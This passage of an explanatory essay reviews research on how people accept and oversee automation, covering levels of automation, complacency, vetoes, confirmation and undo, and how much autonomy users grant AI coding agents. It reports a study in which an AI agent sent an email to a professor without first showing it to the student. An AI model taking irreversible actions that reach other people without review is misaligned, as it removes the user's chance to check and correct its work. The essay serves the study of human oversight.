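Anthropic suggests that users gradually come to trust the agent, but acknowledges that some may be changing the default to suit a preference they already had. Another possibility is that reluctant users drop out. The data cover people who signed up after September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was using the agent several times a day, which people who dislike it don't do. Comparing the early and late sessions of the same users would show whether individuals change their minds.

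Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the higher rate doesn't prove that experienced users supervise more carefully. Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, because she can refuse the next one, and an agent that runs longer without stopping gives its user more opportunities to interrupt.

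Automatic approval also doesn't necessarily take away the decisions developers want to keep. A developer can let the agent edit files and run tests without asking, then read the finished code and decide whether to approve it before it goes into the product.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who decides what in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A language model identified the decisions and counted them all equally, so the percentages don't reflect how much each decision mattered.

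People who knew more about the task let the agent do more at a time. Each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. The difference shrank but remained after Anthropic accounted for the kind and value of the work. Expertise therefore doesn't always make people want to do every part of a job themselves. The experienced loan consultants at the German bank objected to almost the reverse of this arrangement.

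## Do people who dislike high automation rely on it less?

Low acceptance can go with too little reliance before a tool arrives and too much afterwards. For example, an ambulance service that asks its dispatchers about a new tool before buying it may hear enough objections to drop the idea. If it buys the tool anyway and the tool is usually right, the same dispatchers may end up sending whatever it proposes, even if their opinion of it is just as low.

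### Use, disuse and misuse

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined three terms for what operators do with automation. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch it on or off. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Misuse is relying on it too much, for instance by failing to monitor it or following its advice without thinking.

Disuse and misuse depend on how good the tool is, as well as on what the operator does with it. Ignoring a tool that is usually wrong isn't disuse. Neither term depends on the operator's attitude. A dispatcher who resents the tool but approves its proposals without reading them is misusing it as much as an enthusiast who does the same.

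*Can Less Be More?* (De Vries, Franke and Schrills, 2025) cites a study in which clinicians came to feel that they were competing with a system that recommended an answer and argued for it, and some stopped using it. It also cites a study in which people followed an AI's recommendations even when these contradicted the available information and their own assessment.

Misuse is often due to complacency, which means monitoring a tool less closely than its errors warrant. A good tool encourages complacency because checking it rarely turns up a mistake. Suppose a tool proposes the wrong ambulance once in 200 calls, and a dispatcher handles 50 calls per shift. If each check takes 20 seconds, she would spend more than an hour checking, spread over four shifts, to find one mistake on average. She may be tempted to stop checking whether or not she likes the tool.

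### Trust against self-confidence

John Lee and Neville Moray studied people who ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control parts of it by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. In 1994 they concluded that operators tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job themselves.

Suppose a dispatcher rates her trust in the tool at 6 out of 10 and her confidence in choosing ambulances herself at 8. The rule predicts that she will choose them herself. Then a motorway pile-up brings in a dozen calls at once, and her confidence drops to 4. The rule now predicts that she will use the tool, even though she trusts it no more than before and may not like it any better.

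Lee and Moray also found that individuals were biased towards either manual or automatic control. If our dispatcher dislikes the tool, she might use it only when her trust exceeds her confidence by more than one point. That wouldn't change either prediction, because the difference is −2 on the quiet shift and +2 during the pile-up. Her dislike would change the prediction only when her trust exceeded her confidence by a point or less. Similarly, the quiz participants who paid to bet on themselves gave up small advantages to keep control, but hardly ever large ones.

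In real tasks too, a heavy workload can lead people to use automation they don't trust. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which people who trusted automation more generally used it more, but a heavy workload weakened this relationship.

The rule predicts whether an operator will hand over a task. It doesn't predict how closely she will watch the tool afterwards.

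### The same trust, but fewer corrections

Rebensky and colleagues measured both trust and checking, using data from 41 people who each supervised four simulated drones on four five-minute military missions. The drones flew themselves and photographed possible targets, which had to be labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end of each mission, the participant chose a convoy route to avoid enemies. The researchers warned participants that the drones would be right only about 90% of the time. The drones missed two targets on every mission, and whenever they helped with labelling, they also got two labels wrong.

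| How the labelling worked | Rated effectiveness (out of 5) | People who chose a wrong route |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chose every label | 3.7 | 4 |
| Drone suggested a label, participant chose | 3.3 | 0 |
| Drone filled in a label, participant confirmed or changed it | 4.1 | 1 |
| Drone labelled the target, participant could change it later | 3.7 | 2 |

Participants' stated trust in the drones did not differ significantly between the four settings (p = .262). But as automation increased, more participants failed to correct wrong labels. The most errors went uncorrected when the drones labelled targets without waiting, and participants also found the fewest missed targets in that setting.

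The difference probably arose because participants who had to confirm a label opened each target and saw the drone's label, while in the most automated setting the target went straight to a list of solved cases. There, participants would find a mistake only by looking for it. Rebensky and colleagues call this setting "veto", but it corresponds to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because the label took effect before anyone could object. Someone who distrusted the drones but was busy watching four video feeds would leave the same errors in place as someone who trusted them completely.

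Participants checked less at the highest level of automation, but they still identified more targets correctly, with less stress and a lower workload, in the two more automated settings than in the other two. The drones' correct labels outweighed the mistakes that people let through.

The experiment gives only limited information about people who dislike automation. Rebensky and colleagues compared levels of automation rather than participants with different levels of trust in the drones. They also excluded six people as outliers based on their trust ratings and how many photographs they took by hand, which the researchers treated as a sign of distrust. Some of the six may have been people whose distrust changed their behavior. The researchers report no significance test for the uncorrected labels, so the exact differences between settings deserve little weight.

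### Recommending or acting

*Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022) compared automation that recommends an action with automation that carries it out. In a simulated submarine task, participants tracked nearby vessels, classified them, marked where each would pass closest, and dived when necessary. Some worked without automation, some received recommended classifications, and others had the automation classify the vessels for them. Late in the task, the automation began to misclassify vessels.

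Until then, participants had good reason to prefer the tool that acted by itself, although researchers had not asked for their opinion. Both tools lowered workload and improved classification, but people who received recommendations did worse on the parts of the job that the tool didn't help with. People whose tool acted by itself did not do worse, perhaps because they had no recommendations to evaluate.

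When the automation failed, however, people whose tool acted for them were less likely to notice than people who received recommendations. Immediately afterwards, they also classified vessels less accurately than people who had worked without automation throughout. But their situation awareness, or knowledge of what was going on around them, was no worse than that of people without automation, and they performed no worse once they went back to working by hand.

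The most likely explanation is that they could still do the job but didn't realise they needed to. The problem in the snowshoe experiment was different, because students who had trained with an AI that made the decisions were worse at finding defects without it. Training people to work by hand would help with lost skill, but it wouldn't help a skilled operator notice an error she has missed.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) found a similar difference among pilots who had to find and attack targets. It compared full automation with a version in which the computer found and identified the target but the pilot released the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they released the weapon themselves. The researchers recommend leaving that step to the pilot, whatever the pilot prefers, because it improves performance.

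Automation that acts doesn't distract everyone equally, though. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) point out that only some studies of partly automated cars, where the driver is supposed to keep watching the road, found that drivers looked away much more often with the automation on.

### The higher the tree, the harder the fall

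Many human factors researchers expect more automation to help while it works but cause more trouble when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, illustrate it with software that helps surgeons find their way inside the body. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but disrupt their work more when it fails.

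The main evidence is the group's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Few of the papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome, treating conditions as tied if they didn't differ significantly. They calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. A tau of +1 means the outcome always rose with automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no consistent direction.

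| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit during normal operation is well supported (p < .001), but the costs are less certain. The results for performance after a breakdown (p = .03) and situation awareness (p = .05) come from one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double both p-values, putting them above the usual cut-off. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relationship in four.

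A separate analysis covered six experiments in which the more automated tool went beyond analysing information to selecting an action. In these experiments, the correlation was stronger both for normal performance (+0.68) and for performance after a breakdown (−0.90). The researchers concluded that problems are most likely when automation starts selecting actions, and that operators who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

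The controllers in Bekier's study stopped accepting automation at roughly that boundary. If the drawbacks begin there, their reluctance may reflect sound judgement about risk as well as a wish for control.

The evidence that performance after a breakdown drops sharply at the boundary is weak, however. Judging by the published results for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is an average of −0.82 and −1. Members of the meta-analysis team ran both experiments. Tau also uses only rankings, so a value of −0.90 shows that performance nearly always got worse as automation increased, but can't show whether it dropped sharply at the boundary.

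### Nuclear crews who disliked it and coped

The trade-off may also be specific to students doing unfamiliar tasks in a laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students. Three of those four measured situation awareness, and none found that it declined with more automation. The only one of the four that measured performance after a breakdown found no effect. But two of the four were very small, with six participants in one and three per condition in the other, so they could easily have missed a real decline.

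Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack model with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out test procedures either manually or with one of three increasingly automated versions of a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness rose with automation, although the model predicts that it falls. Workload and performance when something failed didn't change measurably.

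Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections:

- A valve in the plant failed, while the procedure system itself kept working.
- The measure of situation awareness was about which plant readings were important, when it should have been about their current values.
- Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the crews' own ratings, which fitted the lumberjack model.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference in performance.
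- The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the failure.

The objection about the valve matters most for complacency. A working procedure system could easily help a crew find a broken valve, and more automation might help it more. But that is weak evidence of whether the crew would notice if the system told it to open the wrong valve. The result is still useful, because operators also have to catch faults in the plant. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each objection and stood by their conclusion.

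The crews' ratings matter most for the link between acceptance and reliance. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), crews with more automation rated their cooperation with the system as worse (F(3,63) = 14.69) and reported more of the difficulties that come from being left out of the work (F(3,63) = 5.12). By the usual calculation, the degree of automation explains about 41% and 20% of the remaining variation in these ratings, respectively. For situation awareness, the same calculation gives only about 11% (F(3,63) = 2.68), although Jamieson and Skraaning report 30%, apparently from a test for a steady upward trend.

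These experienced operators thought that working with the system got worse as it did more, yet their measured performance stayed about the same. Their opinion may have had no effect on what they did. Or, because they felt left out, they may have watched the system more closely, and that extra attention could have offset the harm that automation would otherwise have done. We can't tell from performance scores which explanation is right, because a crew can get the same score by checking everything or by trusting a system that happens to be right.

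Other nuclear studies don't settle the dispute. In an earlier experiment that Jamieson and Skraaning describe, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting situation awareness, workload or performance during failures. Most participants were engineers working alone, not licensed crews. Tao, by contrast, found the pattern the lumberjack model predicts for normal operation. Operators using the most automated of three kinds of procedure performed well with a lower mental workload, but their situation awareness declined.

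### When less automation also misleads people

Operators may not check a tool properly even when they make more of the decision themselves. De Vries and colleagues tested this with 11 doctors and 10 medical students who diagnosed and treated forearm fractures in children. Each participant used two versions of a support system. One recommended a diagnosis and treatment and gave reasons. The other, less automated version let participants propose their own answers and compare the feedback it gave on each. Medical experts had written all the output in advance, including wrong advice in three of the 12 cases.

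De Vries and colleagues suggest that the students relied too much on the less automated version. When the advice was wrong, students scored 0.70 points lower with that version than with the one that recommended an answer, while doctors scored 0.27 points higher. The students may not have known enough to propose a good alternative or to recognise bad feedback on it. If so, an employer who lowers the level of automation to make staff think for themselves might find that experienced staff do think more but beginners make more mistakes.

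But the difference between students and doctors was not significant (p = .211), and de Vries and colleagues rejected all their hypotheses. The students' drop of 0.70 points is no larger than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. A note under the published results also reverses the meaning of the plus and minus signs. If the note is right, students did better with the less automated version. The rest of the paper suggests the note is a mistake. Even if it is, the study justifies a larger experiment but is not evidence that novices over-rely on less automated tools.

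In a small example of how preference and performance could diverge, the students thought the less automated version was slightly better at helping them tell possible diagnoses apart, even though they apparently made more mistakes with it when its advice was wrong. The difference in opinion between students and doctors could also be due to chance (p = .130).

### What a low acceptance score predicts

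A low score is most useful when operators can leave the tool off. Even then, Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw found that early intentions only weakly predict later use. If most dispatchers say they don't intend to use an optional tool, their employer should still expect many of them not to use it, but can't be sure which ones will change their minds.

When staff must use the tool, a low score may predict complaints or resignations better than it predicts refusals. It could also predict workarounds, as when the loan consultants altered customers' data. The records might still show that staff followed every decision.

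A low score is an even poorer guide to whether an operator will catch the tool's mistakes. Suppose two dispatchers each receive 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong, and each refuses 50. The first refuses exactly the 50 wrong ones. The second refuses 50 at random because she resents being told what to do. On average she misses 47 or 48 of the mistakes, sending the wrong ambulance each time, and refuses as many good proposals. Both dispatchers follow the tool 95% of the time, and both might give it the same low score.

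Dislike could also make an operator more careful. To test this, researchers would have to measure each operator's acceptance of a tool before she starts using it, then record how many of its mistakes she catches, both when it recommends an action and when it acts by itself. If dislike does make people more careful, those with the lowest acceptance should catch the most mistakes without refusing more of the good proposals. This advantage might shrink when the tool acts by itself, because even a suspicious operator may not have time to find and correct its mistakes.

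## Can a tool choose and act without taking control away?

An employer could protect operators' control by automating less, but it would lose much of the speed and accuracy that automation provides when it works. Some researchers deny that designers face this trade-off. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels made it look unavoidable, because a single scale treats every increase in automation as a loss of human control. He puts automation and human control on separate axes, so a design can be high on both.

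An airbag has high automation and low human control, since nobody has time to intervene. A piano is the opposite, because people play it for the satisfaction of doing it themselves. Shneiderman wants most tools for complex work to combine high automation with high human control, like surgical robots that let surgeons make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach organs.

In that example, the surgeon still decides where to cut and the machine helps carry out the action, so it doesn't show how someone keeps control when the tool also selects the action. A dispatcher might set a policy, such as always keeping one ambulance near the motorway, and let the tool pick vehicles within it. She would control the policy but not which vehicle goes to a particular call. Shneiderman's framework allows such a design, but he supports the framework with examples rather than experiments, and experiments are needed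 to find out whether she would feel in control. Folstad, Engen and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in Human-Machine Networks*, conclude from case studies in air traffic management, emergency management and crowd evacuation that automation may strengthen human agency by sharing out responsibility and tasks. Case studies can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens.

Johnson and colleagues have a different objection to single scales. A level specifies who does a task, but not how the person and the machine depend on each other while doing it. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, summarises their alternative, co-active design, in which designers analyse these dependencies before deciding what to automate. For example, the ambulance tool may depend on the dispatcher to report a flooded road, and she needs to see the planned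 route early enough to do so. Two tools could both be at level 5 even if only one showed her the route.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) separates two properties of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks using tools such as email or databases. An agent's autonomy is how much it does without human involvement, and its agency is what it can read and change. Agency in this sense is unrelated to a person's sense of agency. An agent that scans new laws around the clock and posts summaries has high autonomy but low agency. An agent that can change official records, but only when an official triggers each step, has high agency but low autonomy.

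Safin and Balta take this distinction from earlier work by Feng and colleagues, who treat the two properties as independent. Safin and Balta argue that the properties are linked in practice, because the less often people check an agent, the less power it should have to do damage. Their diagram of this relationship is a sketch and isn't based on measurements. But limiting a tool's power gives designers another way to preserve operators' control. A tool that can only prepare drafts could work unsupervised for hours, and the operator would still decide what to send.

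### What levels are still good for

Jamieson and Skraaning would consider giving up levels of automation. They cite a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had started with rigid levels for cockpit automation and later dropped them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, and the combinations can't be ranked in a single order from less to more automated. When a speaker at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling asked whether anyone found levels useful, nobody said yes.

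According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber defends levels of automation as useful and wants to keep them until researchers have a replacement. They reply that a model that predicts poorly isn't useful, and that waiting for a replacement discourages people from looking for one. In a 2019 presentation, Kaber proposes a narrower use for levels, in which designers would sketch who might do what early on, then turn to methods such as co-active design for the details. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, also keeps the level as one design choice among several.

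Levels may also help people from different professions talk to each other. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) named eight levels and used them to design controls for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. Two naval experts tried one interface in which the system proposed tasks and another in which it chose and started them itself. Neither was best in every situation, so the team built a third that used different levels for different stages of the work, and two more experts preferred this kind of mixture. Four experts are too few to establish that the names help, but the mixed design avoids one weakness of a single scale, because a high level for gathering information no longer implies a high level for acting on it.

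### Leaving a second real option

In the drone experiment, perceived autonomy rose most when people got a second working button. A dispatch tool could therefore show its preferred ambulance and a runner-up. The dispatcher would have to compare them, and her choice would determine which one was sent.

In the drone experiment, people took longer and made more errors when they had a choice. A designer could limit these effects by showing a second option only when it is nearly as good as the first. If one ambulance would arrive in seven minutes and another in eight, picking the slower one delays help by a minute. If the second would take nineteen minutes, offering it either risks a dangerous delay or gives the operator a choice in name only.

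Options that have no effect might still make people feel more in control. In an experiment reported in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022), people pressed a key to brake a moving circle. The researchers told them that on some trials the circle would stop by itself whatever they did, and it did so on 86% of trials. On those trials, people felt more control over stopping the circle if it flashed when they pressed the key, although the flash had nothing to do with stopping it. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* acknowledges that such illusions raise ethical questions, but suggests that they might keep operators engaged. That seems bad for an operator who has to answer for the result, because she would feel responsible for something she couldn't change. Such illusions also mean that a high rating for felt control doesn't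 prove that a design gives people actual control.

### Asking first

When a dispatcher is too busy to respond, requiring her approval protects her control better than letting her veto the tool's choice. But requiring approval also causes the longest delays at those times, because the ambulance waits until she looks at the screen.

Asking for approval may improve people's feelings less than designers expect. In *Balancing automation and control*, Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026) asked employed adults in Germany to use a chatbot to file a request for a business trip from Hamburg to Munich. One version filed the request as soon as it had the details. The other showed people the details and waited for them to confirm. The analysis covered 462 people, who each used one version.

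Taken together, ratings of trust, autonomy, transparency, ease of use and usefulness differed slightly between the versions (p = .047). But none of the five differed reliably individually, and for autonomy the corrected p-value was 1.000. The strict correction for multiple tests could hide a small effect, most plausibly on transparency (p = .213). But with about 230 people per version, the study would probably have detected a substantial effect on autonomy.

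The task may explain the result. Participants played a fictional employee with a fixed itinerary, so they had little to decide in either version. The autonomy questions covered the whole task, including whether people felt they could decide how to complete it, and one extra confirmation was a small part of the task. Participants had also started the process themselves and wanted the request filed, so the tool did what they had asked when it filed the request automatically.

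In another study, students strongly wanted an AI agent to ask before sending an email for them. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. Students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 out of 5 for this task, and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four. They also trusted the agent least on the email task, at 3.10, compared with at least 3.80 on the others.

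All 20 students mentioned the missing confirmation as a risk. One had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have waited for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning people regret letting an agent act even though it did the job well.

Students rated the email task's success at 3.70 and the other tasks at 4.30 or higher, so some of the regret may have been about the email itself. The researchers also suggest that people object to irreversible actions rather than to high stakes, because a high-stakes task about submitting coursework caused little concern. But in that task the agent only identified the right file and checked for missing material, without submitting anything, so the comparison is mostly between an agent that acts and one that advises.

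Despite their regret, no student was unwilling to use the agent at all, and students rated their willingness to use it with the right safeguards at 4.45. Nobody tried a version that showed the email first, so we don't know how much a preview would have helped. People may ask for confirmation when someone raises the subject but hardly notice its absence when a chatbot files a routine form.

Previews also slow an agent down. Pochampally and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to show every step in advance when each depends on the result of the last. Asking for approval of every action could also train people to click "yes" without reading. It makes more sense to ask only about actions that are hard to undo and reach other people.

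### Letting people undo it

An undo option lets a tool act immediately while the operator still makes the final decision. The best evidence comes from You and Zhou's study of software that recorded when people took their medicine. Of the 53 people who responded, 32 tried all three versions, and 27 of those answered every question. The table gives average ratings out of five, based on the 32 for satisfaction and interruption and on the 27 for the other rows.

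| Rating | Confirm first | Automatic with undo | Fully automatic | Overall difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and control | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 | p = .009 |
| Trust and reliance | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 | p = .021 |
| Confidence and comfort | 3.78 | 4.02 | 3.52 | p < .001 |
| Usefulness | 3.72 | 3.92 | 3.79 | p = .406 |
| Ease of use | 3.78 | 3.96 | 3.97 | p = .091 |
| Satisfaction | 4.06 | 4.31 | 3.22 | p < .001 |
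| Interruption | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 | p = .003 |

Automatic recording with undo scored best on several measures, but You and Zhou report no reliable difference between it and confirming beforehand on any of them. It is safer to conclude that undo did about as well as confirmation, and that both did better than full automation. Seventeen people ranked undo first, twelve ranked confirmation first, and three ranked full automation first.

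The rankings are hard to explain with the technology acceptance model. Hardly anyone put the fully automatic version first, yet beliefs about usefulness and ease of use didn't differ reliably between the versions. With 27 people, the study could have missed modest differences in these beliefs, but something else probably affected the choice.

Loss of control is a possible explanation, but the autonomy ratings overstate the evidence for it. Two of the example items You and Zhou give are about being able to confirm decisions beforehand and undo them easily. The fully automatic version allowed neither, so anyone who answered accurately had to rate it low on those items, whether or not they minded.

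People rated the version with undo as the most interrupting, though not reliably more than the version that asked them to confirm first. Perhaps a message that arrives when people think they have finished bothers them as much as a question beforehand. Some of the older adults whom You and Zhou interviewed preferred full automation because poor memory, weak eyesight or shaking hands made every extra button an effort to use.

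An undo option helps only to the extent that the action can be reversed. Safin and Balta stress that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorised it. A dispatcher can recall an ambulance but cannot recover the two minutes it spent driving the wrong way. A tool can keep an otherwise final action reversible for a while, for example by leaving a record pending. The operator also has to notice the mistake. In the military drone simulation, more errors remained when people could correct a label afterwards than when they had to confirm it.

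### Who starts it, and who sets the level?

A tool can also let the operator decide when it takes over. Pochampally and colleagues cite work by Adam and colleagues suggesting that people feel more in control and more satisfied when they hand over a task themselves, and may show reactance when the system starts the handover. If so, a dispatcher might welcome an automatic dispatch that she started with a button but resent the same dispatch if it started by itself.

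Starting the process isn't always enough, as in the case of the student who asked the agent to send the email. Having to start it also adds to the operator's workload, because she has to remember to ask for help. Someone who forgets to take a pill may also forget to open the app that records it, and a dispatcher with too many calls may not think to hand some over until she is well behind.

Adjustable automation goes further and lets the operator choose how much the tool does. The airlines that dropped rigid levels similarly let pilots pick the combination of features that suited the situation. One reason to offer this choice is that people want different amounts of control. Among 64 students who answered Pochampally and colleagues' screening survey, 42% were comfortable sharing control with a system, 33% preferred mostly manual control, 6% wanted to delegate everything and 5% wanted to do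 everything themselves. The 20 who then used the agent felt much more strongly about approving emails than file searches, so each person would also need different settings for different tasks.

None of them could change the agent's permissions, however, so the study is better evidence that people want such settings than that the settings work. In the forecasting experiments, people used a model more when they could adjust its output. This suggests that such settings might help, but adjusting an answer is different from deciding whether the person or the tool gives it.

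Settings take time to choose, and Pochampally and colleagues warn that people who find them too complicated may allow everything or forbid everything. A dispatcher who turns on automatic dispatch during a quiet hour may also forget about it when the shift gets busy, then wait for a proposal when the tool has already sent the ambulance. Van Tuijn and colleagues list such confusion about who is in charge as a disadvantage of their own design. They suggest choosing the settings before a mission and locking the most critical tasks so that they always require human approval.

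Some systems change the level of automation themselves, for instance when they detect that the operator is overloaded. The operator does not have to adjust it, but also no longer chooses how much to delegate. Operators who dislike losing decisions could mind losing this one most.

### Announcing what comes next

The least intrusive option is to tell the operator what the tool is about to do. *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two experiments in which people supervised an automated aircraft system. Messages about the system's next action improved acceptance and performance.

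The idea comes from research on the sense of agency. In Wegner's theory, that sense requires a thought before the action, and an announcement supplies it. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* proposes that explanations also increase the sense of agency, which in turn makes a system more acceptable.

Le Goff and colleagues expected the messages to increase people's sense of control as well. Even if they did, that wouldn't prove that feeling more in control made people more accepting. A warning also makes an action less surprising and lets people start checking it sooner, which could improve performance by itself. In the earlier study of a semi-automatic robot, advance information didn't change how much control people felt.

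Announcements give the operator nothing new to decide, so they are most useful when she can also stop the action. Each one also interrupts her, and a dispatcher who reads fifty in a shift has less time for her callers. If an announcement shows that the tool is about to do something she would never have done, it may make her less accepting of the tool, as the detailed displays seem to have done with some air traffic controllers.

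### When a veto exists only on paper

A veto can make an operator responsible for decisions over which she has little practical control. A dispatcher may have the authority to veto every proposal, but to stop the tool from sending the wrong ambulance, she has to look at the proposal before the time runs out, recognise the mistake and press the button. If she looks in time at 60% of proposals, recognises half of the mistakes she sees and stops 90% of those she recognises, she will stop 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 27% of the mistakes.

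A five-second veto window may also be too short. Controllers in MUFASA typically took longer than that to refuse a recommendation, even though they had only one advisory tool to watch and knew they were expected to respond.

A more reliable tool can make the problem worse. As automation improves, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what is going on and to be able to take over, which Endsley calls the automation conundrum. The dispatcher is then least able to use her veto well on the rare occasion when she needs it.

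Sometimes operators can't be expected to veto an automated action because they don't know the system exists. Shneiderman cites the MCAS flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, which was involved in two fatal crashes. Its designers believed it couldn't fail, so the manual didn't mention it, and pilots, though in command of the aircraft, weren't trained to override it.

A design's label can also hide the problem. In van Tuijn and colleagues' boats, "human-approved execution" means that the system acts once the operator approves or a visible countdown ends. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale this is a veto, though van Tuijn and colleagues describe the operator as "in the loop". If she is busy with another boat when the countdown ends, the system acts as though she had agreed. An investigator who later reads "human-approved" in the log may blame her for a decision she never saw.

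The level of automation also doesn't settle who should answer for the result. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists this among the criticisms that Kaber himself acknowledges. An employer has to decide it separately, and should first find out what its operators can stop. It could plant wrong proposals in a simulated busy shift and count how many they catch. If they catch only a quarter, it should give them more time, require their approval, or accept the blame for the ones they miss.
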